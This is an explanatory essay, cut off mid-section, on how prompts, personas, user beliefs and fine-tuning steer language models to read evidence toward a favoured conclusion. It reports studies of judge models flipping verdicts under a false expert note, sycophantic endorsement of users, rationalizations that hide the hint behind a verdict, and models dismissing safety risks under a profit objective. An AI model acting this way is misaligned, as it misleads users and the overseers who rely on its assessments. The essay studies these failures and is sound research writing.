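# Whether language models can be steered to read any input as supporting a chosen conclusion

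## When an input supports a conclusion and when it only seems to

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. People now use them to assess evidence, for example to check an answer against its sources, triage a safety report, or judge whether a study supports a claim. These judgments are useful only if they depend on the evidence. Researchers have therefore tested how much the judgments depend on other things, such as a sentence in the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) that favours one conclusion.

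*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model judged whether another AI system's research answer about films met a list of requirements. The answer named the Wikipedia cast page for *Captain America: Civil War* and gave it a footnote number, but no web address. With nothing else in its prompt, the judge wrote that the reference "implies the URL" and passed the answer with a stated confidence of 0.88. The researchers then added a false note saying that a senior domain expert had already reviewed the work and found it incomplete. The judge ran the same searches, fetched the same pages and noted the same footnote, but now wrote that the answer merely described the page without linking it, and failed the answer with a confidence of 0.82. The judge passed the answer in all three runs without the note and failed it in all three runs that included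 it.

*Steering* means changing a model's conclusion through its prompt, its training or planted text while the evidence stays the same. *Motivated inference* means reading the evidence to fit a conclusion already favoured, which fairly describes what happened to the footnote. *Arbitrary inference* is more extreme, because the conclusion does not depend on what the input contains. The film case alone doesn't show whether the judge's inference was arbitrary. To find out, one would have to give the judge answers of very different quality under the same note and see whether it failed them all.

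Steering can also change which evidence a model selects. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was given a claim and a fixed set of candidate sentences, and was prompted to emphasize either supporting or refuting evidence. SmolLM2, a small model, selected different sentences and labeled the claim differently depending on the prompt, although its selections were noisy throughout.

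These effects are only partial. Across four judge models and five sets of tasks, Brown and colleagues measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong when the note was added. It ranged from 3%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs that come with executable tests, to 77%, for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, though that is 36 of only 47 verdicts. The average over all combinations was 31%, and it fell to 11% when the note came from someone who admitted to only skimming the work. Adding one line to warn the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut Sonnet's rate from 18% to 5%. But the warning also made the note less helpful when Sonnet was wrong. The note corrected 30% of Sonnet's wrong verdicts without the warning and 12% with it.

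### The weight of a verdict

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, puts a number on what such a verdict is worth. Write the belief in a claim as odds: the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, or how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and an observation with a ratio of exactly 1 is not evidence for or against the claim. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the resulting change in log-odds is called the *weight of evidence*. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this quantity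 to measure how far each new experimental result moves a model's forecast, because it separates the effect of the result from the model's initial forecast.

Suppose somebody gives a claim a probability of 0.30, which is odds of 3 to 7, and hands a document to a reader who must answer "supports" or "does not support". The reader may be a person or a model. A responsive reader answers "supports" 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The ratio is 4, the odds become 12 to 7, and the probability rises to 0.63. If the same reader answers "does not support", the ratio is 20/80, and the probability drops to 0.10. Now compare a reader under pressure to find support, and one who finds it everywhere:

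| Reader | "Supports" when the claim is true | "Supports" when it is false | Likelihood ratio of "supports" | Belief after "supports" | Belief after "does not support" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Steered | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Fixed | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.30 | never happens |

The steered reader is right more often than the responsive reader when the claim is true, but this doesn't help, because it also approves most false claims. Its rare "does not support" is stronger evidence than the responsive reader's, with a ratio of 1 to 6. So when a model is under pressure to agree, its disagreement deserves more attention than its agreement.

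A general rule sits behind the table. The probability of a claim C splits into two parts according to the answer S ("supports") that the reader gives:

P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S)

The left-hand side is the belief held before seeing the evidence. The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. The expected belief after seeing the evidence therefore equals the belief before seeing it. The responsive reader answers "supports" 38% of the time overall, and 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 gives 0.30. The steered reader answers "supports" 77.5% of the time, and the sum is again 0.30. If a reader would answer "supports" for every input, P(S) is 1, the second term vanishes, and P(C | S) equals P(C), so the answer carries no information about C, however detailed the argument that comes with it.

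Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, since witches pretend to be good. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Spee could see the pattern because he had met many of the accused. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one version of the reasoning, and each version sounds like an argument on its own. A single transcript from a language model has the same limitation, so the paired runs with and without the expert's note matter because they show how the model reasons when the input changes.

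A person who mistakes a steered reader for a responsive one raises their belief from 0.30 to 0.63 whenever the reader answers "supports", when it should rise only to 0.37. Across all the reader's answers, their belief ends at 0.51 on average, and at about 0.47 even when the claim is false. This drift breaks the rule that people should not be able to predict which way new evidence will move their beliefs. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests models for such predictable drift.

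In practice, one has to estimate figures like the 95% and the 70% by asking the model both ways. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) does something close to this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Under a prompt that set the tone of a casual friend, the model agreed with one stance on cats and dogs in 100% of trials and with the opposite stance in 95%, a difference of one answer with 20 trials per stance. That question is a matter of taste and has no right answer, but the rates were also close, at 90% and 74%, on a question about sugar that the study classes as a soft fact. Agreement there gives a ratio of about 1.2 at best, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence. On the shape of the Earth, the same model under the same prompt agreed with one stance in 0% of trials and the other in 100%, so its agreement was fully informative.

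In the film case, the judge was not obviously wrong to lose confidence after reading the expert's opinion, since such opinions are ordinarily evidence. Brown and colleagues chose the note only to contradict the judge's own verdict, but nothing in the prompt revealed this. Under Bayes' rule, a sound reader would update the odds once, by the opinion's likelihood ratio, and give the footnote the same weight as before.

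In another of their cases, a database migration, the judge came fairly close to that. It confirmed that all 200 records had arrived and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then openly deferred to the expert and failed the run with a confidence of 0.70. A reader can discount the deference and still use the record count. In the film case, the note changed how the judge read the footnote itself. One could still defend the judge there, since the requirement was a little vague and an expert's verdict is some clue to how strictly to take it. That defence is harder to make for a text-editing task in which the judge marked the work down for breaking a requirement the task had never stated.

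### Motivated reasoning in people, and the word "motivated"

The idea that a preferred conclusion can bias how people read evidence comes from psychology. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard statement of the idea, distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion, whatever it is, and tend to use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular conclusion and tend to use the methods most likely to produce it. On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal search memory for supporting facts and rules, find some, and feel justified, without noticing that a different goal would have led them to different ones. She called the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase from earlier work.

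People who cite Kunda's account often leave out one of its limits. Those who want a conclusion still need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give the conclusion up when they cannot build one. In one experiment, Kunda and a colleague led mostly extraverted subjects to believe that introversion helps academic success. These subjects then rated themselves as less extraverted than other subjects rated themselves, but still as extraverts, because the facts limited how far their wish could change their judgment.

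Researchers have applied these methods to language models. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), psychologists induce an accuracy goal by asking for an even-handed reading or by warning subjects that they will have to justify their opinions. They induce a directional goal by naming party leaders or scientific experts who approve. The false expert note is a directional cue.

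Whether anything in the model corresponds to the goal is a separate question. Kunda defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a reasoning task, and even in people its influence on reasoning was controversial. Critics in the 1970s argued that conclusions attributed to motivation might have seemed more plausible to the subjects because of what they already believed. Experiments on bodily arousal partly answered this objection by showing that subjects who could attribute their arousal to another cause no longer shifted their attitudes. It is hard to see what the equivalent experiment on a language model would be.

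*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether models have motivation, and says at the outset that a model's reports about its own motivation may not indicate how it will behave. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) takes models to lack beliefs in the human sense, so it defines confirmation bias by behaviour alone, as a tendency to amplify the framing of the user's prompt. "Motivated" is best understood in the same behavioural sense, as describing output in which the reading changes with the favoured conclusion while the evidence stays the same. The term does not settle whether the model wants anything.

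### Prompts, chains of thought and fine-tuning

A language model splits its prompt into short pieces of text, computes a probability for every piece that might come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. The prompt usually includes a system prompt, in which whoever deploys the model sets out its role and rules, and a user message, which contains the request or the document. The model receives instructions and evidence together in one sequence, but their position still has some effect. Brown and colleagues found that their note shifted verdicts most when it was in the system prompt or a last user message, and about half as much when it was in the middle of the material under review.

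*The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) includes its prompts in full, and they show how little prompting it takes to steer a model's reading of a document. The system prompt cast the model as a financial operations assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products and listed seven company policies. The user message contained one document with an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace incidents rising from 1 to 2 to 4 over three quarters, and a reassuring comment from an in-house specialist. In some trials, an added paragraph named profitability as the primary objective but also warned against missing material risks.

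Across 3,600 trials on eight models, that paragraph raised the share of verdicts that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The effect varied widely between models. o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini moved by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B barely moved. All eight models are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

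According to So, the parallel with Kunda is exact. The limit she described does reappear, since every model escalated unambiguous dangers regardless of its objective. But his explanation for the shift in verdicts is less secure than the shift itself. He argues that the direction of the objective drives it, relying largely on one result, that an objective naming only safety left verdicts almost unchanged (+0.6 points). Yet "sound business judgment" moved verdicts by 7.2 points, nearly as much as profit did (8.3), and that phrase doesn't obviously favor a particular verdict.

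A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can change the answer. Early versions relied on prompting alone, but developers later trained models to reason at length by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more probable. In a follow-up, the profit effect that So measured in o4-mini shrank from about 20 points to 3 when he set the model to reason at high effort. This is at most weak evidence that more reasoning reduces the effect, because he ran only ten trials per condition.

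*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model's internal numbers, so its effects persist across conversations, whereas a prompt affects only its own conversation. Developers fine-tune most assistants towards answers that people prefer, which could teach them to agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds only a weak preference for agreement in three preference datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

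### Writing a case, reaching a verdict, showing the influence

Experiments on steering answer three different questions, and a result on one of them is easily mistaken for a result on another.

Whether a model can write a case for any conclusion is a question of skill. The model used the footnote to justify a pass in one run and a fail in the next, and data-analysis agents with opposite prior beliefs have produced opposing analyses of the same dataset. This skill isn't necessarily a fault, since lawyers and debate coaches have it too, but it makes the model's arguments weaker evidence. If a model can argue equally well for a claim and for its denial, the existence of a good argument has a likelihood ratio near 1.

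*Does the model's own verdict change?* A model might argue either side on request and still give the same judgment when asked for one. The answer can also depend on which output the researcher counts as the verdict. In So's experiment, the profit paragraph raised dismissive verdicts on a cluster of near-accidents on one factory shift by only 1.0 point, but it cut recommendations to inform the board by 10.5 points.

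A model's text may not reveal that it was steered. In the database case it did, because the judge's text gave the expert as the reason. In the film case, the passages that Brown and colleagues print mention a missing link but not the expert. The researcher So measured verdicts and reasoning separately. More than 99% of the chains of thought acknowledged the risk with or without the profit paragraph, but adding the paragraph raised the share that used the objective to dismiss the risk from 24.2% to 36.1%. When he had the verdicts scored again with the reasoning hidden, the shift was still 6.7 points.

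A plausible explanation is weak evidence of what produced a verdict. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model can correctly predict a person's choice and then give persuasive reasons that have nothing to do with what led to it. The reasons a model gives for its own verdict can also be unrelated to what produced it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) proposes that a model may commit to a hinted answer before it writes any reasoning, then write a justification that never mentions the hint.

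## Requests for support and users who state a belief

The simplest way to steer a model is to ask it to argue for a claim. The resulting arguments can influence their readers, including other models. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured that influence on common-sense questions, where people should hardly need an argument.

The study used 100 questions from two standard tests, one about social situations and one about general knowledge of everyday life, and kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer for each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote one short argument for and one against each of the 200 answers. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that a bedroom is private, and its argument against was that many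 people share theirs.

People then rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each combination, which gave 3,000 ratings to compare with 1,000 from an earlier study without arguments. Seventeen language models rated the same material with and without arguments, adding 13,600 ratings. On the social questions, the average rating changed as follows:

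| Raters | Correct answer, argument for | Wrong answer, argument for | Correct answer, argument against | Wrong answer, argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.26 | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.49 |
| 8 OpenAI models | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 |
| 9 other models | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 |

The general questions gave similar results. The first figure is the oddest because people found correct answers less plausible after reading an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes readers doubt that it is obvious. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and the pattern would be much the same if the second group of raters had avoided the ends of the scale.

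The arguments contained no new evidence, only circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely if true, yet they made raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without arguments, people rated the correct answers to the social questions 1.76 points above the wrong ones. The gap shrank to 1.03 when every answer came with an argument for it, and adding an argument against each answer did not restore it (0.97). When wrong answers came with only a supporting argument and correct answers with only an opposing one, people rated the wrong answers slightly higher, at an average of 2.81 compared with 2.72. On the general questions, people still preferred the correct answers under this treatment, but both groups of models preferred the wrong ones on both tests.

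### Asking for support compared with stating a belief

A user may also steer a model just by stating a belief, without asking for an argument. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared these two ways of steering. Each prompt stated a user's belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, and ended with a question for the model to answer with yes or no and a brief explanation. Half of the prompts also asked the model to focus on reasons and evidence either for or against that belief. The 160 prompts covered ten topics, from abortion and the French Revolution to gravity and the angles of a triangle, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times on six models.

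They report three effects:

- The *manipulation effect* is how far a model's answers follow the request, with "yes" counting as obedient after a request for support and "no" after a request for a challenge. A model that ignores the request answers the same way both times, so it obeys in 50% of cases, and anything above 50% is an effect of the request.
- The *confirmation-bias effect* is how far answers agree with the user's stated belief when there is no request. The prompts include each belief and its opposite, and put the question both ways round, so a model with a fixed opinion also scores 50% here.
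- The *balanced-reasoning effect* is how often the model declines to answer yes or no.

| Model | Followed the request | Went against it | Agreed with the belief | Disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 14.0% | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 17.5% | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 25.0% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 27.5% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
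| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 32.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 39.7% | 51.5% | 48.3% |

A request steers these models far more than a stated belief does. Subtracting the second column from the first gives roughly how many percentage points the request moved a model's answers, about 70 for Gemini and 19 for Claude. The same subtraction for stated beliefs gives 13 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5 Nano, while Llama's answers shifted slightly against the user.

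The belief effect is statistically significant for Qwen and GPT-5 Nano. (The paper's discussion names Claude instead of Qwen, but Claude's figures don't support that.) The test probably misses an effect in Gemini. It compares the share of all answers that agree with the user against 50%, so every balanced answer counts as a failure to agree, and Gemini gave more balanced answers than any other model. When Gemini did take a side, it agreed with the user noticeably more often than it disagreed.

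Requests for support also worked on matters of fact. Averaged over the models, answers followed the request 84% of the time on the French Revolution, 75% on whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and 63% on whether DNA carries genetic information. Some models brought up spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where triangles have other angle sums, which can support a change of answer. This is a good example of motivated inference, because the fact is true but the user almost certainly wasn't asking about curved surfaces. Raising the reasoning setting from medium to high made no systematic difference in the three models that have one. Balanced answers never exceeded 11% on any topic, but the prompts had demanded a yes or no.

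It is less clear how much of the manipulation effect is actually manipulation. When a user asks for supporting evidence, a model that answers "yes" may be giving its own judgment or just stating the conclusion it was asked to support. The prompts don't separate the two, so a high obedience rate partly measures how well a model follows instructions, which people usually want it to do.

Writing a one-sided case on request is not in itself a fault, as *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* also allows. A one-sided answer is fine for a user who wants to hear only about the alleged harms of the flavouring MSG, but it misleads a user who wants to know whether to keep eating it. The problem arises when one-sided text is used in place of an assessment. This happens when the model answers "yes" to a question of fact because the user asked for support, or when someone passes the case on without the request that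 produced it. A reader who knows that the model had to argue for the claim can disregard the fact that it did and check the details, but someone who receives only the argument has no reason to treat it this way.

### How common agreement is in ordinary use

Most people who consult a model about their own lives don't ask it to take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often models do so anyway. They gave 11 models three sets of texts and counted how often the answers explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Overall, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

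The researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as deception or forgery, the endorsement rate was 47%. On 3,027 general requests for advice, it was 48% higher than among people, who endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that 39%, which suggests that the 48% means percentage points. That would put the models' endorsement rate at about 87%.

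These rates exclude answers that took no explicit side. The median model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so the 47% corresponds to about one in ten of all its answers. The preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), notes that the human answers used as the standard came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, and so probably reflect American norms. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are no longer the leading ones.

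The forum result still limits how much such an endorsement should count as evidence. If the forum's verdicts are right, the average model clears 51% of the people who are at fault. Even if it also cleared everyone who is blameless, the likelihood ratio would be 100/51, or just under 2. Someone who thought they had a 50% chance of being in the right should therefore raise that to at most 66% after the model clears them.

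People appear to give a model's agreement more weight than that. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that was set up either to affirm users about as often as commercial products do, or not to. Those who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. In another of the experiments, telling participants that the reply came from an AI instead of a person made no significant difference to how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

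### When a user's opinion is evidence

One serious objection to counting all movement towards the user as a failure is that a user's opinion can be evidence, like the expert's note in the film case, and users often know things that the model doesn't. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so that their opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4. If this user disagrees, a model that gave its own answer a probability of 0.55 should fall to 0.23 and change its answer. A model that started at 0.99 should fall only to 0.96 and keep its answer. An experiment that counts only changed answers would classify the first model as sycophantic and the second as sound, although both updated as the rule requires.

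Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, deal with this by using a stranger as a control. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral, given a piece of evidence. They asked once with no opinion in the prompt, once with a sentence saying that somebody with a common first name believed in the outcome, and once with "I" in place of the name. Their measure of sycophancy is the difference between the last two:

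sycophancy = log-odds with the user's belief − log-odds with the stranger's belief

The reasoning is that an opinion treated only as information should count about the same whoever holds it, so the difference should be near zero. It was above zero in all six models, but its size varied greatly. Converted from logarithms, changing the name to "I" multiplied the odds by about 3.2 in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, by about 1.4 in Mistral 7B, and by less than 1.1 in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini shows why the control is useful, because it moved a fair distance towards the user but moved about four fifths as far for a stranger.

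The control assumes that a user's view deserves no more weight than a stranger's, which won't always be true. A user who asks a model about a negotiation may have taken part in it, and their view then deserves more weight than that of an unknown person with an ordinary name. Moving towards the stranger's view isn't automatically rational either, since the model has no information about the stranger. The measure detects special treatment of the user, but deciding whether that treatment is excessive requires further judgment.

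Atwell and colleagues also propose a second measure, which checks each model against itself. They ask the model for the probability of the outcome X before any evidence, and for the probability of the evidence E if X is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule, written without odds, then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after the evidence:

P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

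The Bayesian error is the distance between this figure and the estimate the model gives. The user's belief increased the error when the model had already moved too far on the evidence, and reduced it when the model had moved too little. This follows almost arithmetically, since raising an estimate that is already too high moves it further from its target. The researchers describe the improvements as being right for the wrong reason.

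This second measure separates rational from irrational movement less well than the first. The formula leaves out the user's opinion, which amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. The control with the stranger was meant to avoid that assumption. The models were also poor Bayesians before anyone expressed an opinion, with a typical error of around 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the user's belief changed that error by no more than 0.06 in any model when all cases are taken together.

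Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested more recent models: two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the claim. These claims resemble the planted hints used in other studies of hidden influences on reasoning. The models followed the user more often than an unknown third party, in line with *BASIL*, but they followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's.

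In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. The researchers argue that sycophancy about facts is mainly an overreaction to information in the prompt, and that approval-seeking explains less of it than people tend to assume. The first claim seems well supported. The audience test is weaker evidence for the second, because training on human approval could have produced a habit of deferring that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

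Both studies found that some of what earlier work called sycophancy is ordinary responsiveness to information, and that models still give users somewhat more weight than strangers. Neither study specifies how much weight a user should get. Shapira and colleagues deliberately leave this open, arguing that the answer depends on the model's intended role and the stakes. Their account covers only claims of fact, and they found no consistent evidence that the behavior it describes shares a mechanism with the personal validation measured in the *Science* study.

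### What reduces it, and at what cost

If deference to users is part of a general readiness to learn from the prompt, then reducing one may reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues found signs of this in all their tests. For this comparison, they added questions that the models had got wrong, with a claim in favour of the correct answer. Opus 5 followed users less often than Sonnet 5 did, but it also followed reliable sources less often. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet, and the suggestion of a source described as reliable 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. Prompts that warned a model against sycophancy lowered both rates together, with a correlation of 0.87 across the four models.

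The researchers found a similar link inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, and general abilities stayed almost intact. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources, including correct ones, even though the researchers had used no examples of such corrections to choose the weights. When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same.

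Training can reduce the extra weight a model gives to the user's opinion, though the results so far are mixed. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in two ways on answers that agreed with Bayes' rule. BayesSFT, which trains the model to repeat its own most consistent estimates, cut the extra weight of the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds. But it also raised the weight of a stranger's opinion from about zero to 0.66, so the model became more even-handed partly by deferring more to the stranger. BayesDPO, which trains the model to prefer the more consistent of two estimates, left more of the user's extra weight in place (0.41) but raised the stranger's less, so total movement fell slightly further. When averaged over repeated answers, total movement fell under BayesDPO and rose under BayesSFT.

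MoLaCE, the method proposed in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, works on the wording of the question and needs no retraining. The problem it addresses is that a model may answer "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful?" and "What evidence challenges the view that MSG is harmful?" as though the facts were different. It doesn't put both questions to the model and combine the answers. Instead, it combines several internally altered versions of one model, in three steps:

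1. Run a few pairs of prompts that differ only in their slant, record the model's internal activations for each, and average the differences. The result is a direction v that roughly corresponds to the slant.
2. While the model answers a new question x, add a multiple α of v to its activations, with α running from −3 to 3. Each α gives a version of the model that leans one way or the other, and its own probabilities p<sub>α</sub>(z | x) for the next piece of text z.
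3. Average these probabilities with weights w<sub>α</sub>(x) that depend on how closely the prompt lines up with v:

P(z | x) = Σ<sub>α</sub> w<sub>α</sub>(x) p<sub>α</sub>(z | x)

The most demanding test requires a model to answer a question correctly under a neutral wording and under both slanted ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral 7B did this for 30% of questions without MoLaCE and 59% with it. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4% to 23%, and Phi-3 Mini only from 21% to 23%. Having several copies of a model debate the question and then vote, a more familiar remedy, made results worse on the same test. Mistral fell to 12% and Phi to less than 1%, presumably because copies with the same leaning reinforce each other's answers.

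MoLaCE also raised accuracy under the neutral wording, for Phi from 27% to 45%, so part of its benefit has little to do with slanted questions. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, it lowered the share of questions that Llama answered correctly under all three wordings from 59% to 50%. The results also depend heavily on the weights, since a plain average over the altered versions was sometimes less accurate than the unaltered model. Because the method changes activations while the model runs, people who can reach a model only through a company's chat window cannot apply it themselves.

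## Political personas weighing numerical evidence

A belief stated in a prompt is usually the user's, but a *persona* prompt gives the model itself an identity or a set of beliefs, such as those of a conservative Republican, and the model answers as that person. To test whether a persona changes how a model reads evidence, researchers need a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's politics, and psychologists already had one.

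In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues (2013) showed 1,111 American adults the results of a fictional experiment. In one version, some patients with a rash used a new skin cream and others did not. The participants saw the four counts below, without the percentages, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

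| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

In the problem Kahan and colleagues gave participants, patients who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. With the cream, 223 of 298 patients improved (75%), compared with 107 of 128 (84%) without it. The researchers picked the numbers so that two shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. One is to compare only the cream users who got better with those who got worse, a ratio of three to one, which ignores that most patients without the cream got better too. The other is to note that twice as many patients improved with the cream as without it, which ignores that the group using it was more than twice as large. Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

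Other participants got the problem as a study of cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The four numbers stayed in the same places, but the columns now counted cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. Crime fell in 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of those without, so the data count against the ban. A liberal Democrat who stops at the 223 cities with a ban where crime fell gets a welcome but wrong answer. A conservative Republican dislikes that answer and has a reason to work out the rates. Swapping the column headings reverses their positions. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, so if politics predicts who gets it right, something besides arithmetic is affecting the answers.

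Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin-cream table. On the gun ban, people were more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their side, by 25 percentage points among those who scored low on a test of numerical skill and by 45 points among those who scored high. Skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's side. High-scoring Democrats were 32 points more likely than low-scoring ones to be right when the ban had reduced crime, but only 11 points more likely when it had increased crime. Kahan and colleagues conclude that skilled partisans check the numbers only when a shortcut gives them an answer they dislike.

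The basic effect has replicated well. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four earlier replications, including an Australian one about climate change. They found the effect again among 746 mostly British participants who read about immigration policy. They found no sign that numerical skill made the effect stronger, but they had planned for 1,600 participants and could have missed a modest difference.

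Prior beliefs may explain part of the effect, as in the older studies of motivated reasoning. Participants with average politics were 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed crime rising under a ban, which Kahan and colleagues attribute to a common expectation that such bans don't work. Someone who is unsure of their arithmetic may take a surprising result as a sign of a mistake, whether or not they care about guns. A language model could misread a table for the same reason, since it picks up expectations from its training text.

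### The same test with assigned politics

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight open and proprietary models eight personas covering four political and socio-demographic attributes. In two tasks taken from studies of people, the models had to tell true headlines from misinformation and evaluate numerical scientific evidence, including evidence on gun control.

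Assigning a persona made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. On gun control, models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate the evidence correctly when the correct answer suited their assigned politics. Both effects were smaller in other combinations of model and persona. Prompts meant to remove the bias were mostly ineffective, whereas a one-line warning had helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 discount the false expert note.

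The loss on headlines is weak evidence of motivated inference, because a persona can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to a favoured conclusion. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found an extreme case in ChatGPT-3.5, a model since replaced. When told to answer as a physically disabled person, it scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tests than when told to answer as an able-bodied one, because it made false assumptions about what disabled people can do. The gun-control result is stronger evidence, because accuracy there depended on which answer was correct, whereas general carelessness would have lowered accuracy in either case.

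How serious the 90% difference is depends on whether it compares probabilities or odds. If it compares probabilities, accuracy on unwelcome evidence was at most 53% in the worst case, because accuracy on welcome evidence cannot exceed 100%, and 100/1.9 is about 53. On a question with two possible answers, that is close to guessing. But statistical models of right and wrong answers often compare odds, and in odds the same figure would fit an accuracy of 80% on welcome evidence and 68% on unwelcome evidence. A persona with those rates would give the welcome answer in 80% of cases where it is true and 32% where it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The unwelcome answer would have a ratio of 3.4, so either answer would still be informative.

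### Models without an identity to defend

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* reached a different result without using personas. The study used ten models from five companies to repeat four political experiments that had originally involved 8,558 people. In one original experiment, participants read about an American energy law and gave their opinion of it. Those told beforehand that they would have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position. The other three dealt with fracking and carbon nanotubes, with oil drilling and an immigration bill, and with tax cuts and an education bill.

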